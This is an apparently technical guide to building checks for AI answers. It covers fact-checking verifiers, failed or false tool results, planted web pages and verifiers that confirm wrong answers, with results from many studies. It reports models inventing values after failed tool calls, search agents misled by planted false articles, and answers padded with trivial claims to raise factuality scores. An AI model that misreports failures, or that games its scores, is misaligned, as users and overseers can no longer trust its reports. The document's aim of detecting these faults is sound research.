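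About 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that marked every claim as supported would have scored higher than VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE. These three systems read only search snippets. The support for a scientific claim is often spread across a paper and rarely fits in a snippet, so they mark supported claims as unsupported. GPT-Researcher, a report-writing program that the researchers adapted to check claims, makes the opposite error by accepting documents as support when they are merely on the same topic.

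Checking claims in groups lowers the share of correct verdicts by seven percentage points, a loss that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues describe as minor. But nearly all of that loss comes from false confirmations, which rise from about 24% to about 44% of the unsupported claims. For a report with 200 claims, checking in groups reduces the cost from $232 to $42 but misses almost twice as many errors.

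DeepFact-Eval probably has an advantage on this test, because its verdicts were used to revise the answer key. The researchers first had specialists with PhD-level training judge claims from their own fields. Hidden among these were some claims whose status was already known, most of them deliberately falsified, and the specialists got only 60.8% of them right. In three further rounds, the specialists saw an automatic checker's verdicts and reasons, and revised their own verdicts where they found the checker's case stronger. The checker was DeepFact-Eval in two of those rounds. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%, so the revisions improved the key, but they may also have moved it towards DeepFact-Eval's verdicts on claims whose status was not already known.

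The 60.8% figure also bears on Marcus's objection to SAFE. He wanted it compared with expert fact-checkers instead of crowd workers, but on claims this hard, experts working alone made too many mistakes to serve as a standard. They did much better when they had a specific verdict and its evidence to challenge. When a checker's verdict was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert kept the right verdict about five times as often as they abandoned it.

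## Finding wrong queries, failed calls and unreliable evidence

A wrong verdict rarely reveals which step of the check went wrong. The verifier may have searched for the wrong thing, the search may have failed, the page may have been false, or the verifier may have misread a good page. Each fault needs a different repair, so a check should log the claim, the query, the status of the call, the evidence and the verdict. A record for the claim about where the painter Francis Bacon died might look like this:

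```text
claim     Francis Bacon, the painter, died in London
query     Francis Bacon death London
status    OK, 3 passages
evidence  "Francis Bacon, philosopher and statesman, died in London in 1626"
verdict   pass
```

The claim is false, but the record contains no error message. The only sign of a problem is that the claim is about a painter, while the query omits the word "painter" and the passage is about a philosopher.

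### Queries that test something else

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) sorted failed web searches by cause. The models were answering questions rather than checking claims, but both tasks require writing a query, choosing a source and reading it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about fixed past facts, bad queries caused 57.8% of the failures, poor or outdated sources 27.5%, and misread evidence 14.7%. On questions about recent changes, such as who runs a company now, the shares were 39.4%, 47.9% and 12.7%.

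These shares are approximate, and those for GPT-5 on recent questions add up to 107%. The paper also describes a sample of 150 wrong answers per model on past facts, but GPT-5's reported accuracy implies that it gave only about 73 wrong answers.

Code can catch many wrong names and dates by checking whether those in the claim also appear in the query and in the passage that the verifier relied on. If the verifier has to copy out the sentence behind its verdict, code can also confirm that the sentence occurs in the evidence. A mismatch should prompt a review of the record rather than fail the claim, because a passage may refer to Bacon as "the artist".

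Sometimes the log contains no query because the model never searched. The answers to Kale's recent questions had all changed since the models were trained, but the four models skipped the search on 6% to 12.5% of these questions and answered all of those wrong. The simplest fix is to have code run the search every time. Kale tried a program that sent each question to Google and gave the model a summary of the first two results. GPT-5's accuracy on recent questions rose from 71.4% to 90.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 60.8% to 85.3%. Some of this gain must come from always searching, but the built-in search tools may also have returned worse results than Google.

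Repeated searches are another warning sign. GPT-5 answered 81.1% of the recent questions correctly after one search and 69.2% after two. The second search may not have caused the lower accuracy, since models search again mostly when a question is hard.

A program can also test the wrong claim. In the sheep problem, the generator answered 250 and the right total was 260. Suppose the verifier writes this:

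```python
print(sum([20, 80, 160]) == 260)   # the answer under test was 250
```

The program prints True and the wrong answer passes because the verifier corrected the answer and then tested the correction instead of 250. A reader can spot this in the log, since 250 appears nowhere in the program. The code that runs the check can prevent it by setting `answer = 250` itself and requiring the program to compare its result with `answer`. If the answer passes, the same code can run the program again with a different value. If the program still prints True, either both values are solutions or the program doesn't depend on `answer`.

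Programs that don't run are easier to find, because the log holds an error message instead of a result. The verifier can read the message and rewrite the program, and if it still fails after a few attempts, the verdict should be "undecided". Strong models seldom make this mistake. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, had 15 models write Python to extract answers from long tool responses. Code that failed to run caused almost none of the wrong answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their programs ran but computed the wrong thing. (A verifier may also choose the wrong kind of tool, for example by searching the web for the result of a sum.)

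### True evidence for a neighbouring question

Even a good query can return an accurate page about a slightly different question. Someone who asks which film officially won Best Picture may get a page about the film the presenters mistakenly announced first. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They wrote close variants of each question that had different answers, then took the search results for the original question and added documents that correctly answered the variants.

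Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for web research, whose accuracy on the XBench benchmark fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. Tongyi gave the neighbouring question's answer 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions. The added documents appeared in both models' search results in all 100 runs that the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Gemini's advantage may therefore have come from choosing pages better rather than reading them better.

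On another benchmark, however, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added documents, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model presumably replaced many of those answers with other wrong ones. The researchers propose, but did not test, a stricter remedy in which a separate step compares the evidence with the question. For a factual claim, this step could list the person, event, date and version, and mark whether the passage matches each one.

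### Failed calls that look like successes

A search engine can be down, a database can return an empty field, and a page can load as unreadable text. The verifier should then report that it has no evidence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models do so, using 1,024 items in which a model must call a tool and the tool always returns something unusable. For instance, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns `#Zx!!`.

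The main results cover the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to provide the requested value. When told to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash misreported 97 of the failed calls (14.10%). It presented a value in 96 of these and gave a false reason for refusing in the other.

| What the tool returned | Status shown to the model | Failures misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% |
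| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Nothing | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model reported every failure that the tool had marked as an error. It made mistakes only when the status was "ok" and it had to detect the problem itself. The figures for placeholders and corrupted text probably overstate the danger, since they also count answers that just repeat the unusable text. A user who reads "The current balance is #Zx!!" can see that something is wrong, unlike one who reads an invented sum.

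One remedy is to inspect the result in code before the model sees it and turn an unusable result into an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. A simple version could be:

```python
def retrieval_status(reply, field):
    data = reply.get("data")
    if reply.get("status") != "ok" or not isinstance(data, dict):
        return "FAILED"
    if data.get(field) in (None, "", "[REDACTED]"):
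        return "FAILED"
    return "OK"
```

This function would still accept `#Zx!!`, so a field that should hold a number also needs a test that it does.

The remedy the researchers tested is an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before the answer. Misreported failures fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or 6 of 688. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a status to report, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an accepted alternative to answering. But their instruction also lists what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or a redacted value, which may explain part of the improvement.

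The status line is easy to search for in a log. At least 99.7% of responses marked FAILED honestly reported the failure, while 46% to 49% of responses without the line gave an unsupported value. The verdict should therefore be "undecided" when the line is missing.

Every call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a usable result. The tests of the status line used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model. Three other models also misreported failures, and the smaller ones did so more often.

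The effect of a hidden search failure depends on how a check treats claims it can't settle. If searches return nothing without reporting an error, T1's Wikipedia check would pass every claim, while a check that fails unsettled claims would reject them all. A sudden run of identical verdicts is therefore a reason to check whether the tool is working.

### False results that look right

A tool can also return a well-formed value that is wrong. In *When Tools Lie* (October 2026), Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi gave 31 maths problems, and tools for solving them, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the trials, a hidden program was set to replace the result of one tool call with a plausible error. For example, a solver asked for the roots of x² − 11x + 24 = 0 returned only 8, when the roots are 3 and 8.

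Both models solved every graded problem when they had correct tool results and no second look. The table shows how they did when given a false result, with and without a second look.

| Second look | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Compulsory review of its own work | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
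| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

In the compulsory version, the system intercepted the model's first answer and told it to check its reasoning, tool use and result before submitting again. In the optional versions, the model could call a fresh reviewer or a tool that checked the answer with a different calculation, but it usually didn't. The two models together used the reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the checking tool in 19 of 55. They answered correctly in 25 of the 26 trials where they used either one.

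This doesn't show that reviewing one's own work is better than asking a fresh reviewer. The models may have called the reviewer mainly when the error was obvious, and Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi did not test a compulsory fresh review. The experiment shows that making a check available is not enough if the model decides when to use it. Compulsory review also did little harm to accuracy here. On problems with correct tool results, each model wrongly challenged a result in 1 of 31 trials, and its final answers were still right.

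The perfect scores probably overstate how well compulsory review would work elsewhere. Without a second look, Haiku gave only eight wrong answers and Sonnet five, so the percentages are imprecise. In 11 of the 55 compulsory trials, the model repeated the same call and received the right value, which a broken tool would not have returned. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, so a model could notice the error by doing the sum itself, which isn't possible for the calculations that most need an interpreter.

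*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) includes a small experiment that shows how much a lasting fault can reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was given a calculator for 100 problems from GSM8K. The false calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the model repeated a calculation. The model solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator results and 14% with the false ones. Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than the Claude models, and it had no compulsory review.

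Repeating a call can clear up a passing fault, but if the fault lasts, the second result agrees with the first and looks like confirmation. A different calculation is a better test, such as substituting the roots back into the equation, using another library or making a rough estimate. Some false results also break a simple rule. In the example above, 11² − 4 × 24 = 25 is positive, so the equation must have two real roots, and a solver that returns only one has missed the other.

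### When searching again does not help

In its main experiments, *Don't Blindly Trust It* changes only what a search returns, which is either the right pages, no pages or paragraphs from the wrong pages. The model, prompt and number of steps stay the same. One test set, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one page, and its score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the right answer. The other, FEVER, has claims to check against Wikipedia, and its score is the percentage of correct verdicts.

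| Test | Model | Right pages | No pages | Wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Every model did worse with the wrong pages than with none, but the FEVER scores may exaggerate the harm. They are far below what guessing would give, so the models must have favoured one kind of wrong verdict. FEVER has a label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. If the models often chose it after reading irrelevant pages, those verdicts were reasonable, even though they were marked wrong.

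Wrong pages that were more believable also did harm. Qwen scored 9.5 on HotpotQA when the search returned only related pages that lacked the answer. One bad page does much less damage if the verifier keeps looking and the next pages are good. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen scored 39.1, close to its score with the right pages throughout.

The researchers then repeated each query and accepted the result only if the repeats agreed well enough. This helped Qwen but hurt Llama. When bad evidence was frequent, the method rejected nearly all of it for Qwen and accepted no bad result that the researchers could measure. The final answers still improved only a little, because the model had to answer from memory once the evidence was rejected. Llama's memory was much weaker than Qwen's, as its score of 2.9 without pages shows.

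A tool check can return "undecided" after rejecting the evidence, an option these experiments didn't give the model. Searching again is then worthwhile if it uses a different query or reaches another source. If the new search finds nothing better, the verifier shouldn't answer from memory unless the log marks the verdict as coming from memory.

Hedging in a log is not a reliable sign that the model has discounted bad evidence. Qwen's runs with more hedging in the first step tended to fail rather than recover. The model expressed uncertainty but still followed the misleading page.

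### Good evidence, wrong reading

A model can also misread correct evidence. Kate and colleagues measured this with 1,298 questions about hotel bookings, company filings and similar data. The answer to each question was in a long tool response written in JSON, a common format for labelled data. These responses averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the source. The best of the 15 models scored about 77%. Strict scoring of the answer's format explains some of the errors, but even under the most lenient scoring, no model reached 90%.

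The type of question determines whether a model should read the data directly or write a program to process it. All 15 models did better with a program when they had to filter entries or combine them, into a count or average for example. Ten of the 15 did better by reading when they had to look up a single value. When GPT-4o switched from reading to writing programs, its answers changed from wrong to right on 40% of the combining questions and from right to wrong on 2%. On the lookups, 1% changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Long responses also made misreading more likely, so cutting the evidence down to the relevant part helps. A description of the data's structure helped every model write better programs.

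Verifiers can also make errors with short passages. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced each of a fact-checker's errors through its log. The fact-checker used Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters as its verifier and checked 293 claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC. It made 62 errors on claims for which the collection held evidence, and in 56 of them the verifier had received all of that evidence.

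Kale found that misreading caused the smallest share of failures, but in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues it caused most of them, even without counting the ten errors in which the system's own rules overturned a correct verdict. This is largely because Pavlíček and colleagues searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, so the search was unlikely to miss it, while Kale's models had to find their evidence on the open web.

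In some of the misreadings, the verifier contradicted itself within a single reply. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier found a passage saying the holiday does honour them and reasoned correctly that this refutes the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". Five of the 56 errors in the log followed this pattern. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave fixed evidence to ten models from eight families and found 27 such contradictions across eight of the models. The verdict implied by the model's own labels for the passages was right in 19 of the 27.

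Code can detect this by comparing the verdict with those labels. It should then run the verifier again or return "undecided", since reversing the verdict would have been wrong in the other eight cases.

Such rules can also do harm. Another rule in the same system triggered an extra review whenever a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", to check that the evidence showed who had said what. The noun "states" wrongly triggered it in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states. The review withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. On AVeriTeC, the full set of rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A new rule therefore needs testing on claims with known answers before it can overturn verdicts.

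Larger collections cause a different misreading. When the researchers replaced the small Wikipedia collections with all of Wikipedia, the number of unsettled claims that the verifier correctly left undecided fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. The verifier now found pages on the right subject and gave firm verdicts, although some of those pages may have held real evidence that the annotators had missed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which search snippets are partly relevant but lack the fact needed to verify the answer.

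Anyone who repairs a fault should rerun more than the claim that revealed it, because the verdict on that claim may have become correct by chance. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their checker twice with the same evidence and with random word choice switched off, and 20 of the 293 verdicts changed.

### Outdated, conflicting and planted pages

A page that was accurate when it was written can be wrong today. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the experiments in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) showed that outdated documents can make a model abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying. The log should therefore record each page's date and the date the claim is about. For laws, manuals and other documents that replace one another, code can use a dated list of replacements to reject a version that was no longer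 current.

A verifier should reject a false page that contradicts something it knows but accept a correct page about an event after its training ended, so it can't always trust the page or always trust its memory. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tests models on both cases. Comparing the date of the event with the end of the training data can separate them. If the event is later, the model's memory is no reason to reject the page.

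Current models find conflicting sources hard to handle even when the conflict is easy to see. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of tasks, where the model should complete one version and stop or ask for help in the other. In one example, a file's own data gives its version as 2024 and the official register gives 2025. On average, the 17 models handled both versions correctly in only 28% of the conflicting-evidence pairs, the lowest figure among eight kinds of problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 40%, and GPT-5.5 scored 30%.

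Most of these failures occurred because the model continued when it should have stopped. Across the three kinds of problem that appear only after work has begun, a tool's output already contained the warning sign in 74% of the failures to stop. The tasks involved carrying out instructions rather than checking claims, but the same remedy applies to both. The verifier can label each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, and code can withhold a firm verdict when both labels occur. Pavlíček and colleagues used a rule like this. It changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong, and corrected three of them.

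Planted pages are worse because they are written to be believed. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles, so that models could not answer from memory. For each of 587 questions, they put one convincing false article at the top of the first search's results. The models could search and read without limit, and the true articles remained available.

| Model | Without the false article | With the false article |
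|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so it did little extra searching when the sources disagreed. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% and 93%, which shows the questions were answerable, though this was a small sample from one of the four worlds. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their plain prompt did not ask them to compare sources.

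The typical sign of unreliable evidence in a log is a verdict that depends on one page, usually the first result, with figures or a named study that no other page mentions. A check can require a second source before it accepts a claim. Shah and Ozgur recommend this but did not test it. The requirement should work well in their worlds, where several articles repeat each true fact and usually only one contains the planted claim. On the real web, someone can publish the same falsehood on several sites, and honest sites copy from one another, so the second source must have obtained its information independently of the first.

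### Faults, signs and remedies

| Fault | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Query about the wrong person or date | Names or dates differ between claim, query and passage | Add identifying details from the question and search again |
| No query | A verdict without a tool call | Have code run the search every time |
| Program tests another answer | The answer under test is missing from the program | Let code insert the answer, then rerun with a different one |
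| Program does not run | Error message or timeout | Return the message for a rewrite, then "undecided" |
| Evidence for a neighbouring question | The passage differs from the claim in one condition | Compare the conditions one by one |
| Hidden failure of a call | Status "ok" with an empty, redacted or unreadable value | Turn it into an explicit error and require a status line |
| False but plausible result | Two calls disagree, or the result breaks a simple rule | Make a second look compulsory and use a different calculation |
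| Misread evidence | The verdict contradicts the reasoning or the passage labels | Ask again with shorter evidence, and use code for counts and filters |
| Outdated page | The page is older than the date the claim is about | Log dates and search for a newer version |
| Conflicting pages | Passages on both sides but a firm verdict | Look for the reason, otherwise "undecided" |
| Planted page | One page supports the verdict and no other source agrees | Require a second source with separate information |

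## Preventing checks that confirm wrong answers

A jacket costs 60 after a 25% discount, and the question asks what it cost before. The generator adds 25% to 60 and answers 75. The verifier then writes this program:

```python
print(60 * 1.25 == 75)   # True
```

The interpreter works and the multiplication is correct, but the answer is wrong. The shop took 25% off the original price, not off 60, so the original price was 60 / 0.75 = 80. A better program starts from the answer and follows the story forwards:

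```python
answer = 75
print(answer * 0.75 == 60)   # False, because 75 * 0.75 is 56.25
```

The log of the first check shows no fault. The program ran, it contains the answer under test, and the verdict follows from the output. Rerunning the check with another value reveals no fault either, since 60 × 1.25 does not equal 90.

### How a wrong answer gets through

The jacket program fails because the verifier repeats the generator's misreading of the question. Another kind of program fails because it builds the answer into the test:

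```python
answer = 75
discount = answer - 60
print(answer - discount == 60)   # True for any answer
```

This program seems to follow the story forwards, but it calculates the discount from the answer instead of from the 25%. Here, rerunning it with 90 does expose the fault, because it prints True again.

A check may also cover only part of the answer. Suppose the question also asks how much the customer saved, and the generator answers that the jacket cost 80 and the saving was 15. A program that tests only the price passes this answer even if the saving is wrong, just as substitution passes an answer that omits a solution.

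The wording of a search query can favour pages that agree with the answer being checked. If the answer says that the painter Francis Bacon died in London, the query "Francis Bacon painter death London" favours pages that mention London, while "Francis Bacon painter place of death" does not favour any city. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about claims to help retrieve evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved with each kind of text was not retrieved with the others. The final verdicts changed little, however, so a one-sided search does not always produce a wrong verdict.

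Several pages can also repeat one mistake. If an encyclopedia gives a wrong date and five websites copy it, the verifier finds six pages that agree, but they all share one source. Identical phrasing or the same unusual detail on every page suggests copying. As with planted pages, the remedy is to count independent sources. There appears to be no published measurement of how much this reduces false confirmations.

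Finally, a passage may mention the topic without supporting the claim. A page about Bacon's London studio names the painter and the city, but it isn't evidence that he died in London. To test whether a verifier depends on its evidence, one can swap the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Verification Mirage* did this with questions about medical images, replacing each image with the most similar other image from the same kind of task. The verifiers still passed 66.4% of the wrong answers they had passed before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Most of their approvals therefore didn't depend on the details of the image. Because the two rates are close, the swap can show that a verifier makes little use of its evidence, but not which of its verdicts are wrong. The same test would suit a search check, with the retrieved passages replaced by others about the same person that lack the fact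 in question.

### True claims that mislead and trivial claims that raise the score

Checking a long answer claim by claim doesn't test how the claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark for this problem in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had GPT-4o mini write them up in the new order. In one true account, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version includes only events that happened, but it puts Amy's evening with John first, so the evening seems to provoke the violence and the reader blames the wrong person.

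The researchers measured how often a checker scored a true summary above a shuffled one, so guessing would give 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as its model, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole text with the source, the best result of any checker in the main comparison. The researchers then built a checker that also tests the order of events. It scored over 8% higher than earlier methods that check small pieces separately, but it is still far from reliable. These were mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, and a strong 2026 model might notice many more of the shuffled summaries. Either way, after the claim checks, an answer that tells a story or explains a cause needs one more query about the order and causes it implies.

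Trivial claims cause a different problem by raising the share of claims that pass. If an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports five, it scores 50%. Adding ten statements such as "Bacon was a person" raises the score to 15 out of 20, or 75%, without correcting any of the five errors.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained one version of the small model Mistral-7B to write biographies using obvious facts, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. They also built a filter, Core, that selects claims before the verifier checks them. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and it favours specific claims over those that would hold for almost anyone, such as that the person exists.

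| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

The worthless biographies scored far above the ordinary ones without the filter and far below them with it. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers, as it did on medical questions, where SAFE's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a similar trick, in which adding phrases that contain no facts raised the scores of summaries.

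Inflation matters most to someone who compares models by score or accepts every answer above a threshold. A user who removes unsupported claims one by one would still find all five errors in the example.

### Why repeating the check has limits

The simplest response to an unreliable check is to run it several times and require every run to pass. This works for mistakes that vary from run to run. But if the verifier misreads the jacket question the same way each time, every run accepts the wrong answer, 75.

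Suppose a share $c$ of wrong answers passes every time because of an error that the generator and verifier share. Each run passes the remaining wrong answers at a rate $g$, independently of the other runs. The share of wrong answers that pass all $k$ runs is then

$$c + (1-c)\,g^k$$

With $c = 0.2$, $g = 0.3$ and $k = 3$, this is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.027$, or about 22%. These values are only illustrative. The last column of the table shows the result if there were no shared errors and a single run still passed 44% of wrong answers.

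| Runs that must all pass | Wrong answers passed, with shared errors | Wrong answers passed, without shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 20% | less than 0.1% |

Adding runs can never bring the middle column below 20%, and it also rejects more right answers. If each run independently passes 95% of right answers, three runs pass 86% of them and ten pass only 60%. Runs after the third would therefore reject many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. Halving $c$ to 0.1 would help much more than adding runs, because three runs would then pass about 12% of wrong answers.

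The rule for combining runs also affects how many wrong answers pass. Under T1's rule, an answer passes if at least one of four programs returns True. With the values above, this rule would pass 81% of wrong answers.

*Verification Mirage* provides rough evidence of how common shared errors can be in six small models that answer questions about medical images. In one experiment, each model received a question it had got wrong and answered it again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer.

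Each model also revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier had approved them. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

### Using a different model as the verifier

A verifier that makes different mistakes from the generator should lower $c$. Several experiments support this, although most of them tested verifiers without tools.

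In *Verification Mirage*, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most with answers from unrelated model families. Across 132 pairs of models, they also found that the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more like the generator's. Models from different makers can still solve problems alike, so comparing their solutions to a sample of questions is a better way to choose a verifier than going by the maker's name.

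A verifier from another model family also has to be strong enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to hard maths problems. All three found errors most easily in the solutions of Sonnet, the weakest of them, and Sonnet failed to identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. Replacing a strong verifier with a weaker one from another family could therefore make the check worse.

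Disagreement between two verifiers is another sign that an answer may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. A check can therefore return "undecided" when its verifiers disagree.

A tool can sometimes offset a verifier's bias without a change of model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) showed judges pairs of solutions to hard programming problems. Each pair contained a correct solution that came with the problem and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. When the judges could have the code run, the figure rose from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 38% to 72% for one of the stronger judges. The researchers suggest the judges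 may have favoured text like their own, though a difference in style between the two sets of solutions could also explain the preference.

The tools did not correct every bad judgment. The researchers inspected 30 of the system's failures by hand, and in 18 of them the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

The bias also seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept a correction to their own draft when a program had already confirmed the correction. They showed little or no such reluctance. Using a different model as the verifier may therefore matter less when a program can check the answer, and more when the verifier has to interpret the question.

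### Hiding the answer from the query writer

Another way to avoid a shared error is to withhold the answer from the model that writes the program or search query. In the jacket example, the model would see only the question and write a program that calculates the original price. Separate code would then compare the result with 75. In the Bacon example, the model would receive the question "Where did the painter Francis Bacon die?" instead of the claim that he died in London.

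Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come close to testing this for search. They created small invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, so that models could not answer from memory. Models could make up to eight tool calls to search and open the documents. The task had one version in which the user suggested a wrong answer at the start and another with no suggestion.

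| Model | Accuracy lost because of the wrong suggestion | Fall in how often the search found evidence for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 0.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none | none |

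With the wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models' searches often missed the evidence for the right answer. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found that evidence as often as they did without it, but either didn't open it or still gave a wrong answer after reading it. The larger Claude models scored 1 to 2 points higher with the wrong suggestion than without one. Hiding the answer could therefore help some verifiers a great deal and others not at all. However, a user's suggestion isn't quite the same as an answer to check, because the model may treat it as a hint rather than something to doubt.

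Hiding the answer doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake again, as the small vision models did in 79.0% of cases. *Verification Mirage* therefore adds a step. If the model's second answer differs from its first, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either answer, and its observation determines whether the original answer is kept.

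In the jacket problem, the second attempt might give 80, which doesn't count as a vote against 75. Which answer is right depends on which price the 25% refers to. A fresh copy of the model would have to answer only that question, which should be easier than solving the whole problem again.

In a first trial, this procedure rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that had previously passed, and 12.1% of the right ones. The published counts imply that right answers rose only from about 43% to 46% of those that passed. The researchers report that the finished version lowered false confirmations by 14.6% compared with the best method that only hides the answer. The procedure seems not to have been tested on calculations or web searches. It can't help when both attempts give the same wrong answer, because there is no difference to ask about.

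### Searching for contrary evidence

A verifier can also look for evidence that the answer is wrong. Models don't do this reliably by themselves, as *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed with a game from psychology. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and is told whether they fit too. A player who guesses "numbers that rise by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that they fit, but they would also fit if the rule were "any rising numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, because it fits only the second.

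Most of the models mainly tried triples that fitted their guess. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, tried about seven such triples for every one that contradicted its guess, and it found 41% of the rules. When prompted to build triples opposite to earlier ones in some respect, it found 61%. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, two such prompts raised the average from 42% to 56%. For the five models without reasoning, the prompt to build opposite triples raised the average from about 19% to 25%, but a prompt to track two complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

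In *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one agent searches and proposes an answer, and a second agent running the same model looks for evidence against it and for conditions it fails to meet. In one case, the first agent had settled on Alibaba. The second found that Alibaba's listing year and two facts about its finance chief did not match the question, and the first agent then found the right company, VNET.

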